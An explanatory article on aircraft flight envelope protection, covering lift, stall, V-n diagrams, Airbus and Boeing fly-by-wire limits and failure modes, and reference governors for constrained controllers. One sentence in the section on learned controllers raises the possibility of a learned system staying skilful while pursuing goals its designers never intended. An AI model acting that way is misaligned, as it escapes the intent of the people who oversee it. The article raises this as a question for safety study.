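# Flight envelope protection and reference governors: keeping controllers, including learned ones, where they are known to work

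## What is a flight envelope, and what makes an operating region validated?

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, load factors, angles of attack and attitudes within which a crew may fly an aircraft. Some of its limits are aerodynamic, because a wing loses lift when its angle of attack is too high, and others are structural, because too much load bends and eventually breaks the airframe. Many modern airliners have envelope protection, which is software that resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft past these limits. A reference governor is a more general method from control theory that changes a controller's target when following it would break a limit now or later. Neither is much use unless someone has first established the conditions in which the aircraft and its controller behave as designed.

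### Lift, stall and load factor

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a line from the wing's front edge to its back edge. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level can have a large angle of attack because it meets the air from below.

FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the lift of a wing as

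L = C_L × ½ρV² × S

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a pure number that depends on the wing's shape and on the angle of attack. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift if nothing else changes. In level flight lift has to match weight, so a pilot who slows down must make up for the lost V² with a larger C_L, which means a larger angle of attack. The chapter's drawings show 3° at high speed, 6° in cruise and 12° at low speed.

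This trade works only up to the critical angle of attack, which is 20° for the wing plotted in the chapter. Beyond that angle, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and lift falls rapidly, which is called a stall. In a given configuration and at modest speeds, a wing stalls at roughly the same angle whatever its speed. The "stall speed" that pilots memorise is only the speed at which straight and level flight requires the critical angle.

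Load factor, written n, is lift divided by weight, and pilots express it in g. Straight and level flight is 1 g. In a level turn the lift is tilted, and only its vertical component, L × cos(bank angle), supports the weight. So n = 1/cos(bank angle), which gives 2 g at 60° of bank. At the critical angle C_L is at its maximum, so the extra lift can only come from V². Twice the lift needs twice the V², so the stall speed rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight will stall at about 71 knots in this turn. At 4 g, according to the FAA chapter, the same aircraft stalls at 100 knots, a speed that looks safe on the airspeed indicator.

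### The V-n diagram

On a plot of load factor against speed, an aircraft's main limits form a closed shape. This plot is called the V-n diagram in US regulations and the Vg diagram in the FAA chapter, which gives an example for a light aircraft. The curved left edge is the stall line. The wing can produce at most 1 g at 64 mph, 2 g at 92, 3 g at 112 and 4.4 g at 137, close to what the square-root rule predicts. The flat top is the structural limit of 4.4 g. The right edge is the maximum speed, 225 mph, beyond which the structure may suffer damage or fail. A smaller version of the shape below the axis shows the limits for negative load factors.

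A pilot at 100 mph who pulls back as hard as possible cannot reach 4.4 g, because the wing stalls first. At 180 mph the wing does not stall first, and the same pull can bend it. The corner where the stall line meets the flat top of the diagram marks the manoeuvring speed, below which the stall limits the load. The chapter warns that this protection covers only one full movement of one control in smooth air, and that repeated or combined full movements can break an aircraft even below that speed. At the top and right of the diagram, a pilot or a computer has to keep the aircraft within its limits. Designers usually want a computer on the left too, to prevent the stall itself.

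Airliners have tighter limits than this light aircraft. The US airworthiness rules for transport aeroplanes, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, set the smallest permissible design limit at

n = 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000)

with W the maximum take-off weight in pounds, a floor of 2.5 and no obligation to go above 3.8. The floor takes over at 50,000 pounds, so a large airliner needs 2.5 g. On the negative side the figure is −1 g up to the design cruising speed, shrinking to zero at the design dive speed.

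The structure is designed to withstand more than 2.5 g. The rules define the *limit load* as the largest load that the designers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The *ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times as large, and the structure must hold it for at least three seconds without failing. An aircraft that slightly exceeds the limit is therefore using up deliberate safety margin. Each diagram applies to only one weight and altitude, and the rules require the manufacturer to check every critical combination, so the flight envelope of a real aircraft is closer to a family of such shapes.

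### Controllers and what they act on

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares the measurement with a target and acts to shrink the difference. For example, an autopilot holding an altitude of 30,000 feet raises the nose if the aircraft sinks below it. The target value given to the controller, here 30,000 feet, is the *reference*. The *state* is the list of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines what the system does next. For an aircraft, it includes speed, angle of attack, pitch angle and rotation rates. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as "angle of attack below 12°" or "load factor between −1 and 2.5". A *disturbance* is an influence on the system, such as a gust, that the controller does not set and usually cannot predict.

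An aircraft can be within a limit now and still be unable to stay within it a second later. Suppose the angle-of-attack limit is 12°, and the aircraft is at 10° with the angle growing by 4° per second. Full nose-down control can reduce that rate by 3° per second each second, so the angle will grow by another 4²/(2 × 3), or about 2.7°, before it stops rising, and only 2° remain. The aircraft will exceed the limit whatever anyone commands, even though every instrument reading is still within limits. The V-n diagram does not show this because it plots speed and load factor, but not rates of change. A protection system that responds only at the limit therefore acts too late, and much of control theory's contribution to the subject is working out how early the system must act.

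### Three regions that people confuse

"Inside the envelope" can mean at least three things.

In the widest, physical sense, a flight envelope is the set of conditions in which the aircraft stays intact and a pilot can still fly it. Engineers can only estimate this region, and the legal flight envelope is a smaller region inside that estimate.

The tested region covers the conditions in which someone has flown the aircraft, or at least tested it in a wind tunnel, and recorded the results. It can be smaller than the region in which the aircraft is allowed to fly. For example, the rules in the eCFR require good handling from −1 g to 2.5 g when the aircraft is out of trim (its tail set wrongly for its speed). The manufacturer may fly these tests only from 0 g to 2 g and extrapolate the rest by an acceptable method. If the control forces come close to reversing during the tests, pilots must fly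 the remaining range from that point to the limit. The rule seems sensible, but it means that part of a certified region can be based on extrapolation.

The validated region is the set of operating conditions in which tests or proofs show that a given controller works. It depends on both the aircraft and the controller, so changing the control software changes the region even if the airframe stays the same. A new autopilot may be unvalidated in conditions that the airframe can survive and that test pilots have flown thoroughly.

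A simulated aircraft is a model fitted to data, and it can be flown outside the region those data support. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), a rule on simulators for airline training, uses the term "validation envelope" for the range of angle of attack and sideslip that the data support. That range varies considerably between simulators, depending on how much flight-test and wind-tunnel data went into the model. The FAA found that in most cases the data suppliers had never passed the limits on to the simulators' operators. An instructor could therefore have been teaching upset recovery in a region where the model was extrapolating beyond its data, with nothing on the screen to show it. The agency concluded that operators need to obtain the limits and keep their training manoeuvres within them.

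More testing closes only part of the gap. The same rule requires simulators for full-stall training to model the aircraft to at least 10° beyond the stall, because real crews have reached such angles. In the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the wing stalled at about 14° and the angle of attack peaked at about 27°. But the FAA does not require flight data from angles beyond what is reasonably safe to fly, and it accepts models that engineers have built by analysis. The manufacturer Embraer had told the agency that some full stalls are too hazardous to fly without extra equipment such as a tail parachute, and that deploying the equipment changes how the aircraft behaves in the recovery. Flight data are therefore scarce at the angles where a crew in trouble would most need an accurate model. According to a page on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, simulator models represent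 the aeroplane reliably inside the normal envelope, where they rest mostly on flight-validated data, but may miss the real aeroplane's highly unstable behaviour outside it.

### How a limit gets its number

Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* describes flight tests in which the limits of the airframe and of the controller clearly differ. At high altitude, with flaps and landing gear retracted, a large aircraft begins to shake, or buffet, as its angle of attack increases. The limiting angle is the one at which the buffeting becomes strong enough to deter the crew from going further. This limit falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, so it has to be defined as a curve.

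The tests have two stages. In the first, pilots fly in direct law, a control mode without the protections, and find the limiting angle of attack at various Mach numbers up to the maximum operating Mach number. In the second, they switch to normal law, which has all the protections available, and tune the angle-of-attack protection over the same range. They fly steady and abrupt manoeuvres, up to full back stick. The aim is to give the pilot as much manoeuvrability as possible without ever letting the aircraft exceed the limit found in the first stage.

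The limit has to be found first, with the protection switched off, because the protection prevents the aircraft from reaching it. This first stage measures a property of the airframe. Only the second stage validates the controller, by testing it against the most extreme pitch-up command a pilot can give. The protection also stops the aircraft well short of the measured limit. At high Mach numbers, Airbus sets the largest angle of attack reachable in normal law at the onset of buffeting, when the shaking is mild and far from strong enough to deter the pilot.

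This limit depends on human judgement, because "deterrent" describes what a trained crew will tolerate, and no formula produces it. US certification rules rely on the same kind of judgement. The eCFR lists buffeting that is "a strong and effective deterrent to further speed reduction" among the acceptable signs that an aircraft has stalled. The resulting number is justified by a procedure that people carried out in particular conditions, even though it looks as exact as any other constant in the flight computer.

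The two-stage method is difficult to apply at the high-speed edge. Designers choose a dive speed that the structure must withstand, starting from a standard upset in which the aircraft flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5° below its original one and then pulls up at 1.5 g. The eCFR lets them calculate the speed gained if their aerodynamic data are reliable or conservative. Gusts can raise the required speed. Test pilots then have to demonstrate a dive speed in flight, but speed protection that the pilot cannot override may prevent the aircraft from reaching it.

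The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020) describes a dispute between manufacturers and regulators over testing aircraft beyond the protected range. The manufacturers wanted only a limited, qualitative check there. They pointed out that the most severe gusts are very rare and would carry a protected aircraft past the ordinary upset speed for only a few seconds, and that every test dive puts a crew at risk. They also objected that an aircraft flying with modified control laws does not, in some respects, represent the aircraft that passengers will board. This last objection is correct, since tests with the protection disabled do not validate the normal controller. But tests with it enabled do not show how the aircraft handles at speeds it reaches only when the protection has failed. The working group recommended letting manufacturers disable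 or modify protections for these tests where necessary, replaced some numerical criteria with qualitative ones, and added criteria for failed protections. The committee unanimously accepted the recommendations, which are advice to the regulator, not law.

A protection can also change the limit it enforces. The eCFR allows a manufacturer to design for lower manoeuvring load factors than the standard ones if the aircraft has features that make it impossible to exceed those lower values in flight. The structure may then be weaker because its designers relied on the protection. This means the physical region and the validated region are no longer independent, and a fault in the protection has more serious consequences than it would on an aircraft designed to be safe without it.

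### Learned controllers, and the question

Engineers design the controllers discussed so far from equations, but they fit a learned controller's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, to recorded data or to the results of many simulated trials. This makes its validated region harder to define. Researchers call a situation *on-distribution* when it resembles the data or situations on which the system was trained and tested. If a network practised landings in crosswinds of up to 20 knots, there is some reason to trust it at 15 knots and much less at 40. Resemblance is harder to measure for more complex inputs. Angle of attack is a single number, and a test pilot can raise it until buffeting starts. A learned controller may take in a whole camera image, and there is no agreed scale for how far one image lies from all the images in the training set, nor any physical sign like buffeting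 to mark the edge of the region. Even well inside the familiar range, a controller with a good average score may still respond badly to some situations that fall between the examples.

The software that caps an airliner's angle of attack uses a boundary and measurements of how close the aircraft is to it. It has no information about where the flight is going or whether the runway ahead is the right one. Can software like this keep a controller competent when nobody fully understands that controller? And is competence enough, if a learned system can remain skilful while pursuing a goal its designers never intended?

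## How does a fly-by-wire airliner limit angle of attack and load factor?

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. No cable or rod links the stick to the elevator. The software can limit the angle of attack only because the pilot's commands pass through it first. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire on its airliners with the A320 in 1988, and has made envelope protection a standard part of the flight control software on every programme since.

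A control law is the rule that connects stick position to aircraft response. An Airbus normally flies in normal law, which has all the protections, and falls back to alternate law or direct law after certain failures. Most of the numbers in this section come from Airbus's 2005 training manual for the A330 and A340, as quoted by the pilot James Albright on his website. Other Airbus types use similar numbers.

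### What the stick commands

In normal law, pulling the stick back does not set an elevator angle. It commands a load factor. With the stick centred the target is 1 g, and the computers hold the current flight path, adjusting the elevator and the tailplane as speed and thrust change. With the stick fully back the target is the highest load factor allowed. In the terms of control theory the pilot sets the reference, and a feedback loop moves the elevator until the aircraft matches it. (On the ground and in the last 100 feet before landing the stick acts on the elevator more directly.)

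Load factor alone makes a poor target at low speed. In fast flight a small change in angle of attack produces a large change in load factor, which the pilot feels at once. In slow flight the available range of load factor is narrow, and pilots judge the response by how quickly the nose rotates. Airbus therefore uses a blend of the two called C* ("C-star"):

ΔC* = Δn + V_co × q / g

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate in radians per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V_co is a fixed crossover speed. *Combined Design of Gain-Scheduled C-star and Maneuver Load Alleviation Laws* (Strothteicher and Fezans, 2026) uses a crossover speed of 122 metres per second, about 237 knots. A post in the pilots' forum discussion *AF 447 Thread No. 7* puts the changeover in the A320 at about 210 knots.

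The relative size of the two terms depends on how the airspeed V compares with the crossover speed V_co. In a steady pull-up from level flight, the pitch rate is q = gΔn/V, so the second term of the formula equals Δn × V_co/V. The two terms are therefore equal at the crossover speed, 122 metres per second. At twice that speed, load factor makes up two-thirds of C*, and at half that speed, pitch rate makes up two-thirds. The blend shapes the aircraft's response while the manoeuvre builds up. Once the manoeuvre has settled, a given stick position still corresponds to a load factor.

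This arrangement relieves the pilot of constant small corrections, but it also removes a cue that the aircraft is slowing. A conventional aircraft that slows below its trimmed speed tends to drop its nose, and the pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep it up. An Airbus in normal law trims itself at each new speed, so the stick feels the same at 250 knots as at 180. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380, rules written for that one type, identify this as a hazard near the ground, where a crew may not notice that the aircraft is slow and short of thrust. The rules require another way to alert the crew. The A330 and A340 have a voice warning that repeats the word "speed". The control law also restores the tendency to return to a trimmed speed when the aircraft is slower than the speed at which angle-of-attack protection begins, or faster than its maximum operating speed.

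### Two limits on one command

Because the stick already commands load factor, limiting load factor is simple. Airbus scales the stick so that its full travel corresponds to the limits, which are −1 g and 2.5 g in the clean configuration (flaps, slats and landing gear retracted) and 0 g and 2 g with slats or flaps extended. On an aircraft with mechanical controls, only the size and travel of the elevator limit the load factor. The FAA points out that designers make the elevator powerful enough for the most demanding balance of the aircraft, so in much of the flight envelope a pilot can pull past the structural limit.

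Limiting the angle of attack takes an extra calculation. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, built a simulated aircraft similar to an A320, and its control law shows the steps clearly. The computer turns the pilot's C* command into a load factor and cuts off anything beyond the load factor limits. It then works out the angle of attack that would produce this load factor:

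α = nW / (C_Lα × ½ρV²S)

where W is the weight and C_Lα is the amount by which the lift coefficient grows for each unit of angle of attack. This is the lift equation from the FAA handbook, solved for the angle. A second cut-off then keeps the angle below its maximum, and the computer converts what remains into a pitch rate for the elevator to achieve.

An airliner needs limits on both angle of attack and load factor because the angle of attack required for a given load factor is proportional to 1/V², so halving the speed quadruples it. A 2 g command that is harmless at 300 knots can therefore be far beyond what the wing can deliver at 150 knots, even though it is within the load factor limit at both speeds.

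Both limits apply to the command, so the aircraft itself can briefly exceed them. Strothteicher and Fezans describe a typical control structure that they say is common to three Airbus papers published over 19 years. One path moves the elevator as soon as the command changes, while feedback from the measured load factor and pitch rate removes the remaining error. A fast loop like this tends to overshoot, and Airbus's design rules keep the overshoot within 10%. In a pull from 1 g to 2.5 g, that would mean a peak of 2.65 g, well below the ultimate load of 3.75 g. Gusts can also carry the aircraft past a limit. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321XLR accept this as long as it does not make the aircraft unsafe.

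### One full pull

Suppose an Airbus with a 1 g stall speed of 120 knots is flying level at 250 knots, in the clean configuration, when its computers warn that it is about to hit high ground. The pilot pulls the stick all the way back and holds it there, as Airbus recommends. According to the training manual, airline pilots are not used to flying by load factor, and in an emergency they tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too hard. With the protections working, they can pull fully at once.

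The load factor rises to 2.5 g and stays there. At 250 knots (129 metres per second), this raises the nose by about 6.6° per second. If the nose started 5° above the horizon, it reaches 25° after roughly three seconds. A separate protection limits pitch attitude to between 15° nose-down and 30° nose-up, and the upper limit falls to 25° at low speed. This protection starts to slow the rotation 5° before the limit so that the nose doesn't overshoot it.

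A full 2.5 g pull with wings level therefore cannot last long, and on some aircraft the protections may prevent it altogether. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 allow this if the aircraft responds well to a wings-level pull and can readily reach the required load factor in turns, where the lift curves the flight path sideways and the nose does not have to rise.

Few airliners have enough thrust to sustain such a steep climb, so the aircraft loses speed and the wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the load. When the angle reaches a threshold called *alpha-prot*, the stick switches to commanding angle of attack. The aircraft holds alpha-prot with the stick centred and goes to a higher angle, *alpha-max*, with the stick fully back. Stick positions in between give intermediate angles. Automatic trimming stops, any extended speed brakes retract, and the maximum bank angle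 drops from 67° to 45°. If the pilot lets go of the stick without adding thrust, the aircraft descends gently at alpha-prot.

Our pilot is still pulling, so the angle continues to rise. Between alpha-prot and alpha-max it passes a third threshold, *alpha-floor*, at which the computers set the engines to take-off/go-around thrust. Some conditions inhibit this response, and a pilot can disconnect the automatic thrust. The added thrust gives the aircraft energy but does not cap the angle, which is limited to alpha-max, just short of the stall. If the thrust is too low for level flight at that angle, the aircraft sinks without stalling, even with the stick fully back.

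The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321XLR define the cap, called the "alpha limit", as the largest angle of attack at which the aircraft settles while the pilot holds the control against its rear stop. The aircraft must not stall, whatever the pilot does. To show this, test pilots slow down by no more than one knot per second until the control reaches the stop, hold it there until the flight is steady and then recover. They do this in straight flight and in turns at 30° of bank, with and without engine power, and also fly more abrupt manoeuvres. An aircraft that meets these conditions does not need a stall warning in normal operation.

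According to Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections*, engineers set the three thresholds in the same two stages as the high-Mach limit, except that in the first stage they look for the stall itself. A higher alpha-max gives the pilot more lift but leaves less room for overshoot. The gap between alpha-prot and alpha-max gives the protection room to slow a rapid increase in angle of attack. The same trade-off arises in reference governors, which calculate the necessary margin explicitly.

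### Which limit applies at which speed

Had the same pilot pulled at 150 knots, the angle-of-attack protection would have taken over almost at once, and the load factor would never have reached 2.5 g. By the square-root rule for stall speed, the largest load factor the wing can produce is

n = (V/120)²

with V in knots. At 150 knots this gives 1.56 g, and at 170 knots 2 g. The wing can produce 2.5 g only from 120 × √2.5, or about 190 knots. Below that speed, angle of attack is the active limit however far back the stick is. Above it, the load factor limit takes over, because the wing could produce more lift than the structure is designed for. At 250 knots it could produce 4.3 g.

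This changeover occurs at the corner of the V-n diagram. Strothteicher and Fezans find the same pattern in their simulated airliner, which can reach the full 2.5 g only above its manoeuvring speed.

In flight, the changeover speed depends on alpha-max, weight and flap setting. Alpha-max is below the stall angle, so the protected aircraft needs somewhat more speed for the same lift. If its minimum speed at alpha-max were 125 knots, it would reach 2.5 g at 198 knots. With 20% more weight, the stall speed in the example rises from 120 to 131 knots and the changeover speed from 190 to 208. Extending the flaps lowers both the stall speed and the load factor limit. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots with flaps extended reaches its 2 g limit at 141 knots.

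The angle-of-attack limit varies with configuration and Mach number, but it does not adjust for ice, which can lower the wing's stall angle below the value used in the software.

### Bank and speed

The bank limit follows from the load factor limit. A level turn at 67° of bank requires a load factor of 1/cos 67°, or about 2.56 g, which is almost exactly what the structure allows. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate. If the pilot centres the stick at up to 33° of bank, the aircraft holds that angle. Beyond 33°, the pilot has to hold the stick over to maintain the bank, and the aircraft rolls back to 33° when the pilot releases it. As the bank approaches 67°, the computers reduce the roll rate to zero.

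Overspeed protection works differently because no control surface sets speed directly. Once the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed or Mach number, the computers add a nose-up command of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. If the pilot keeps pushing forward, the stick's ability to lower the nose decreases to zero at about 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum. The bank limit drops to 45°, and an aircraft in a turn rolls level when the pilot releases the stick, which reduces the risk of a spiral dive. According to the training manual, an aircraft in a dive with the stick released slightly exceeds the maximum operating speed before it recovers. With the stick held fully forward, it goes well beyond that speed but stays below its design dive speed.

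These protections can conflict. For example, overspeed protection raises the nose, while angle-of-attack protection limits how far it can rise. The 2023 rules for the A321XLR therefore require that protections acting at the same time not interfere harmfully with each other, and that none take precedence where that would cause harm. The rules also require that the protections not hinder recovery when the aircraft is already outside its limits, perhaps because of severe turbulence. The A330 and A340 have a separate abnormal attitude law for that situation.

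### Soft protections and fighter limiters

An Airbus in normal law has hard protections, which are limits that the pilot cannot exceed while that law is active, even by pulling the stick back to its stop. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reports Airbus's reasoning that such limits help pilots reach the aircraft's maximum performance more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling it. Other manufacturers also use hard protections. According to the FAA, the crew of Dassault's Falcon 6X business jet cannot override its angle-of-attack limit.

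Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, use soft protections, which a pilot can exceed by applying extra force. The difference from Airbus starts with the controls. The Airbus sidestick is passive, meaning the computers do not push back through it. The 777 has a conventional control column and wheel, with actuators that let its computers vary the force the pilot feels.

The 777 also uses a different pitch law. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) calls it C*U and describes its feedback signal as a mixture of pitch rate, vertical acceleration, column position and speed error. The speed term restores the cue that C* removes. If the aircraft slows below its trimmed speed, the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull to keep it up. The pilot can normally remove this force by trimming for the lower speed. The pilot forum thread *B777 Flight Envelope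 Protections* reports that when the aircraft gets too slow, it no longer accepts nose-up trim, so the pilot must keep pulling to fly any slower. The wheel similarly becomes harder to turn in a steep bank. A pilot who overcomes these forces can still stall the aircraft or roll it too far.

Boeing's protections cover stall, overspeed and bank angle, but they set no fixed ceiling on load factor comparable to Airbus's 2.5 g. Lombaerts and colleagues describe the general principle as deterring pilots from crossing a boundary without prohibiting it. Whether pilots should be able to cross it is a long-running dispute. Testers can check a hard limit by holding the stick against its stop and seeing where the aircraft settles, but how well a soft limit works also depends on how a frightened pilot reacts to a heavy control column.

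Fighters also limit angle of attack and load factor, because their pilots routinely fly near both limits. In the F-16, the stick commands load factor, and the highest load factor the pilot can command falls as the angle of attack rises. The two limits therefore form one sloping boundary, whereas an Airbus changes what the stick commands once the angle of attack reaches alpha-prot. The Eurofighter Typhoon's computers limit both quantities too, so its pilot can manoeuvre hard without monitoring either.

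### What disappears after a failure

Hard protections work only while the control law that contains them is active. Normal law depends on computers, hydraulics and sensors, and at least two of the aircraft's three air data references must agree. These units calculate speed and altitude from probes on the outside of the aircraft. According to Airbus, no single system failure removes any of the protections, but some combinations of failures can remove some or all of them.

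The first step down is usually alternate law, which, according to the training manual, follows certain double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems. Depending on what has failed, either roll control works as in normal law, or the stick moves the roll control surfaces directly and the aircraft feels much more sensitive. Direct law follows most triple failures. In direct law, the elevator moves in proportion to the stick, the pilot has to trim by hand, and no protections remain.

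| Protection | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Hard limit at alpha-max | Stall warning only | Stall warning only |
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g clean; 0 g to 2 g with slats or flaps | Same limits | None |
| Pitch attitude | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up (25° at low speed) | None | None |
| Bank angle | 67° | 67° in the first version, none in the second | None |
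| High speed | Automatic nose-up command | Overspeed warning only | Overspeed warning only |

The details of a failure determine which law the aircraft enters. The manual gives the failure of all three air data references as an example of a failure that leads to direct law, but if an A330's computers reject all three because their readings disagree, the aircraft enters a form of alternate law. If the computers or all electrical power fail, the crew can still keep the aircraft stable with the rudder and manual pitch trim while they try to restore one of the laws, but Airbus does not intend them to land that way. If the computers fail to detect a sensor fault, the protections stay active and respond to false data.

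How often a protection may fail depends partly on whether the crew will know it has failed. When the FAA consulted on its rules for the A380, Boeing objected that the aircraft's high-speed protection would be allowed to fail about once in a thousand flight hours, while the 777 had been held to one failure in a hundred thousand. The FAA kept the higher rate because the A380 alerts its crew to such failures and the flight manual includes instructions for responding to them. It judged the overall level of safety to be essentially the same.

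In either version of alternate law, the cockpit display shows "PROT LOST", which can be misleading because load factor protection still works. That protection can continue after an air data failure because accelerometers inside the aircraft measure load factor without using measurements of the outside airflow.

Alternate law keeps the load factor limit but loses the one on angle of attack, so a pull on the stick can stall the aircraft at low speed. At 150 knots, the wing in the earlier example can produce at most 1.56 g. In normal law a full pull is safe at that speed, because the computers hold the angle of attack at alpha-max. In alternate law the stick still commands up to 2.5 g, and the computers can raise the nose past the stall while trying to reach it. The load factor limit does not prevent this, because the wing stalls well below 2.5 g. The pilot may not feel any difference beforehand,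 since the aircraft handles similarly in pitch under both laws.

The crew's remaining defence is the stall warning, which sounds at 1.03 times the stall speed, or about 124 knots for this aircraft in level flight and about 151 knots in a 1.5 g pull. Airbus tells crews they can pull the sidestick fully back in normal law whenever they need the aircraft's best performance. If a stall warning sounds, they must begin the stall recovery procedure immediately, because the aircraft may have switched to a law without the protection.

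## How does a reference governor decide how much of a command to let through?

A reference governor sits between the source of a command and the controller that carries it out. If the system can follow the command without breaking a limit, the governor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it passes on as much as the limits allow and lets the rest through later. A governor calculates its margin from a mathematical model many times a second, whereas Airbus engineers tune the gap between alpha-prot and alpha-max in flight tests.

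*Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) illustrates the method with the equivalent of an object sliding along a line without friction. Its position must stay between −1 and 1, and its speed must not exceed 0.1. The controller can change its speed at a rate of at most 0.1. Time is in seconds, and the unit of length does not matter. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, because acceleration accumulates into speed and speed into position.

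### Why clipping at the limit fails

The simplest protection leaves the controller alone until some quantity reaches its limit, and only then intervenes. Suppose the object is at 0.97 and moving towards 1 at a speed of 0.1. It is breaking no limit. To stop, it needs a distance of

0.1² / (2 × 0.1) = 0.05

and it has only 0.03. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it will reach 1.02. The protection had to act by 0.95, when every reading was still within limits. The aircraft in the earlier angle-of-attack example had passed the same kind of point.

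Clipping one quantity can also leave another unprotected. The survey's controller accelerates the object according to

u = 0.917(v − x₁) − 1.6821x₂

where v is the target position, x₁ the actual position and x₂ the speed. The first term pulls the object towards the target and the second damps its motion. If the object is at rest at 0 and someone requests 0.5, the rule calls for an acceleration of 0.917 × 0.5, or about 0.46, which is more than four times the limit. Suppose the actuator simply delivers its maximum of 0.1 instead. The acceleration is then within its limit, but the object accelerates at the full rate for 1.6 seconds and its speed peaks at about 0.18, well over the limit of 0.1.

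With several actuators, clipping also distorts the command. *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) gives the example of a controller that commands 3 units from one actuator and 1.1 from another, when neither can deliver more than 1. Clipping reduces both commands to 1, so the first actuator delivers the same amount as the second instead of nearly three times as much, which may push the system in a different direction. Many controllers also add up their error over time to remove small, persistent errors. While an actuator is stuck at its limit, the error remains and the sum keeps growing. The system then overshoots its target before the sum can shrink again, a problem engineers call windup.

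The consequences can be worse on an unstable aircraft. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, the same three researchers, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), simulated a modified F-16 that cannot fly stably without its controller. When they commanded a pitch angle of 10°, the controller called for up to 83° of movement from the flaperons, wing surfaces that could move only 25°. When the simulation clipped the controls at their limits, the aircraft went out of control. When a governor instead started the command at about 3° and raised it gradually to 10°, the controls stayed within their limits and the aircraft responded almost as the designers had intended, but more slowly.

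In a linear system starting from rest, a request three-tenths as large produces control movements three-tenths as large. Since 25 is about three-tenths of 83, the governor could initially let through about three-tenths of the 10° request, or 3°.

A reference governor leaves commands unchanged when they would not violate a limit. A common earlier remedy was to make the whole controller gentler so that it seldom reached a limit, but this also slows its response to small, safe commands. A low-pass filter, which smooths every command before it reaches the controller, has a similar drawback.

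### Which commands are safe from here

To look ahead, a governor needs a model of the closed loop, which means the physical system together with its controller. The classical model advances in equal time steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bv(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Dv(t)

Here x is the state, v is the reference that the governor passes on, and y lists the quantities that have limits. A, B, C and D are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. For the sliding object, with steps of 0.1 seconds, putting the control rule into the equations of motion gives

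x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.0917x₁(t) + 0.8318x₂(t) + 0.0917v(t)

and y consists of the position, the speed and the acceleration u. Because u depends only on x and v, the governor can treat the actuator's limit like any other constraint.

The closed loop must already be stable, so that the system settles whenever v stays constant. In this example, deviations from the final position shrink by roughly 8% per step. If the reference stays at v from now on, the model predicts the output j steps ahead as

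ŷ(j) = CAʲx + C(I − A)⁻¹(I − Aʲ)Bv + Dv

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the effect of the starting state, which fades as j grows. The other two together approach the steady output that belongs to v.

The *maximal output admissible set* contains every pair of reference v and state x for which holding v constant satisfies all the constraints at every future step. Whether a command is safe therefore depends on the state. A target of 0.5 is inadmissible when the object is at rest at 0, because the controller would call for an acceleration of 0.46. The same target is admissible when the object is at rest at 0.4, because the controller would call for only 0.092. When the object is at 0.97 and moving at 0.1, no target is admissible.

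This definition contains infinitely many conditions, since each limit at each future step adds one linear inequality in v and x. To get a finite list, designers shrink the set slightly by requiring the steady output to stay inside the limits by a small margin, ε. With ε = 0.01, the sliding object may have targets up to 0.99. After enough steps, the starting state's remaining effect is smaller than the margin, so the output can no longer cross a limit. Without the margin, a response that settles exactly on a limit might keep crossing it by ever smaller amounts, and each step where it did could need its own inequality.

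*A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (Freiheit, Anand and Ossareh, 2020) reviews the standard procedure for finding where the list can end. The computer begins with the steady-state inequalities, then adds those for step 0, step 1 and so on. It tests each new inequality by finding the worst case that the existing list permits. If that case satisfies the new inequality, the inequality is redundant. Once all the inequalities for a new step are redundant, the list is complete. The procedure always ends if the closed loop is stable, the constraints confine y to a bounded region, and the history of y is enough to work out the whole state.

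For the sliding object with a slightly less damped controller, *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) arrives at 36 inequalities. The computer can prepare this list in advance, so the governor only has to check it during operation. A larger margin ε simplifies the calculation but makes the system respond more cautiously, according to *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025).

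### Finding the fraction

The simplest design, the scalar reference governor, chooses a single number k between 0 and 1 at each step:

v(t) = v(t−1) + k(r(t) − v(t−1))

Here r is the requested reference and v(t−1) is the last one the governor passed on. The request goes through in full when k = 1, and the governor repeats its last reference when k = 0. It picks the largest k for which the new reference and the current state form a pair in the tightened set.

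This calculation needs no trial and error. Each inequality in the list has the form

Hₓx + Hᵥv ≤ s

where Hₓ, Hᵥ and s are known numbers. Substituting the formula for v(t) and rearranging gives

k × Hᵥ(r(t) − v(t−1)) ≤ s − Hₓx(t) − Hᵥv(t−1)

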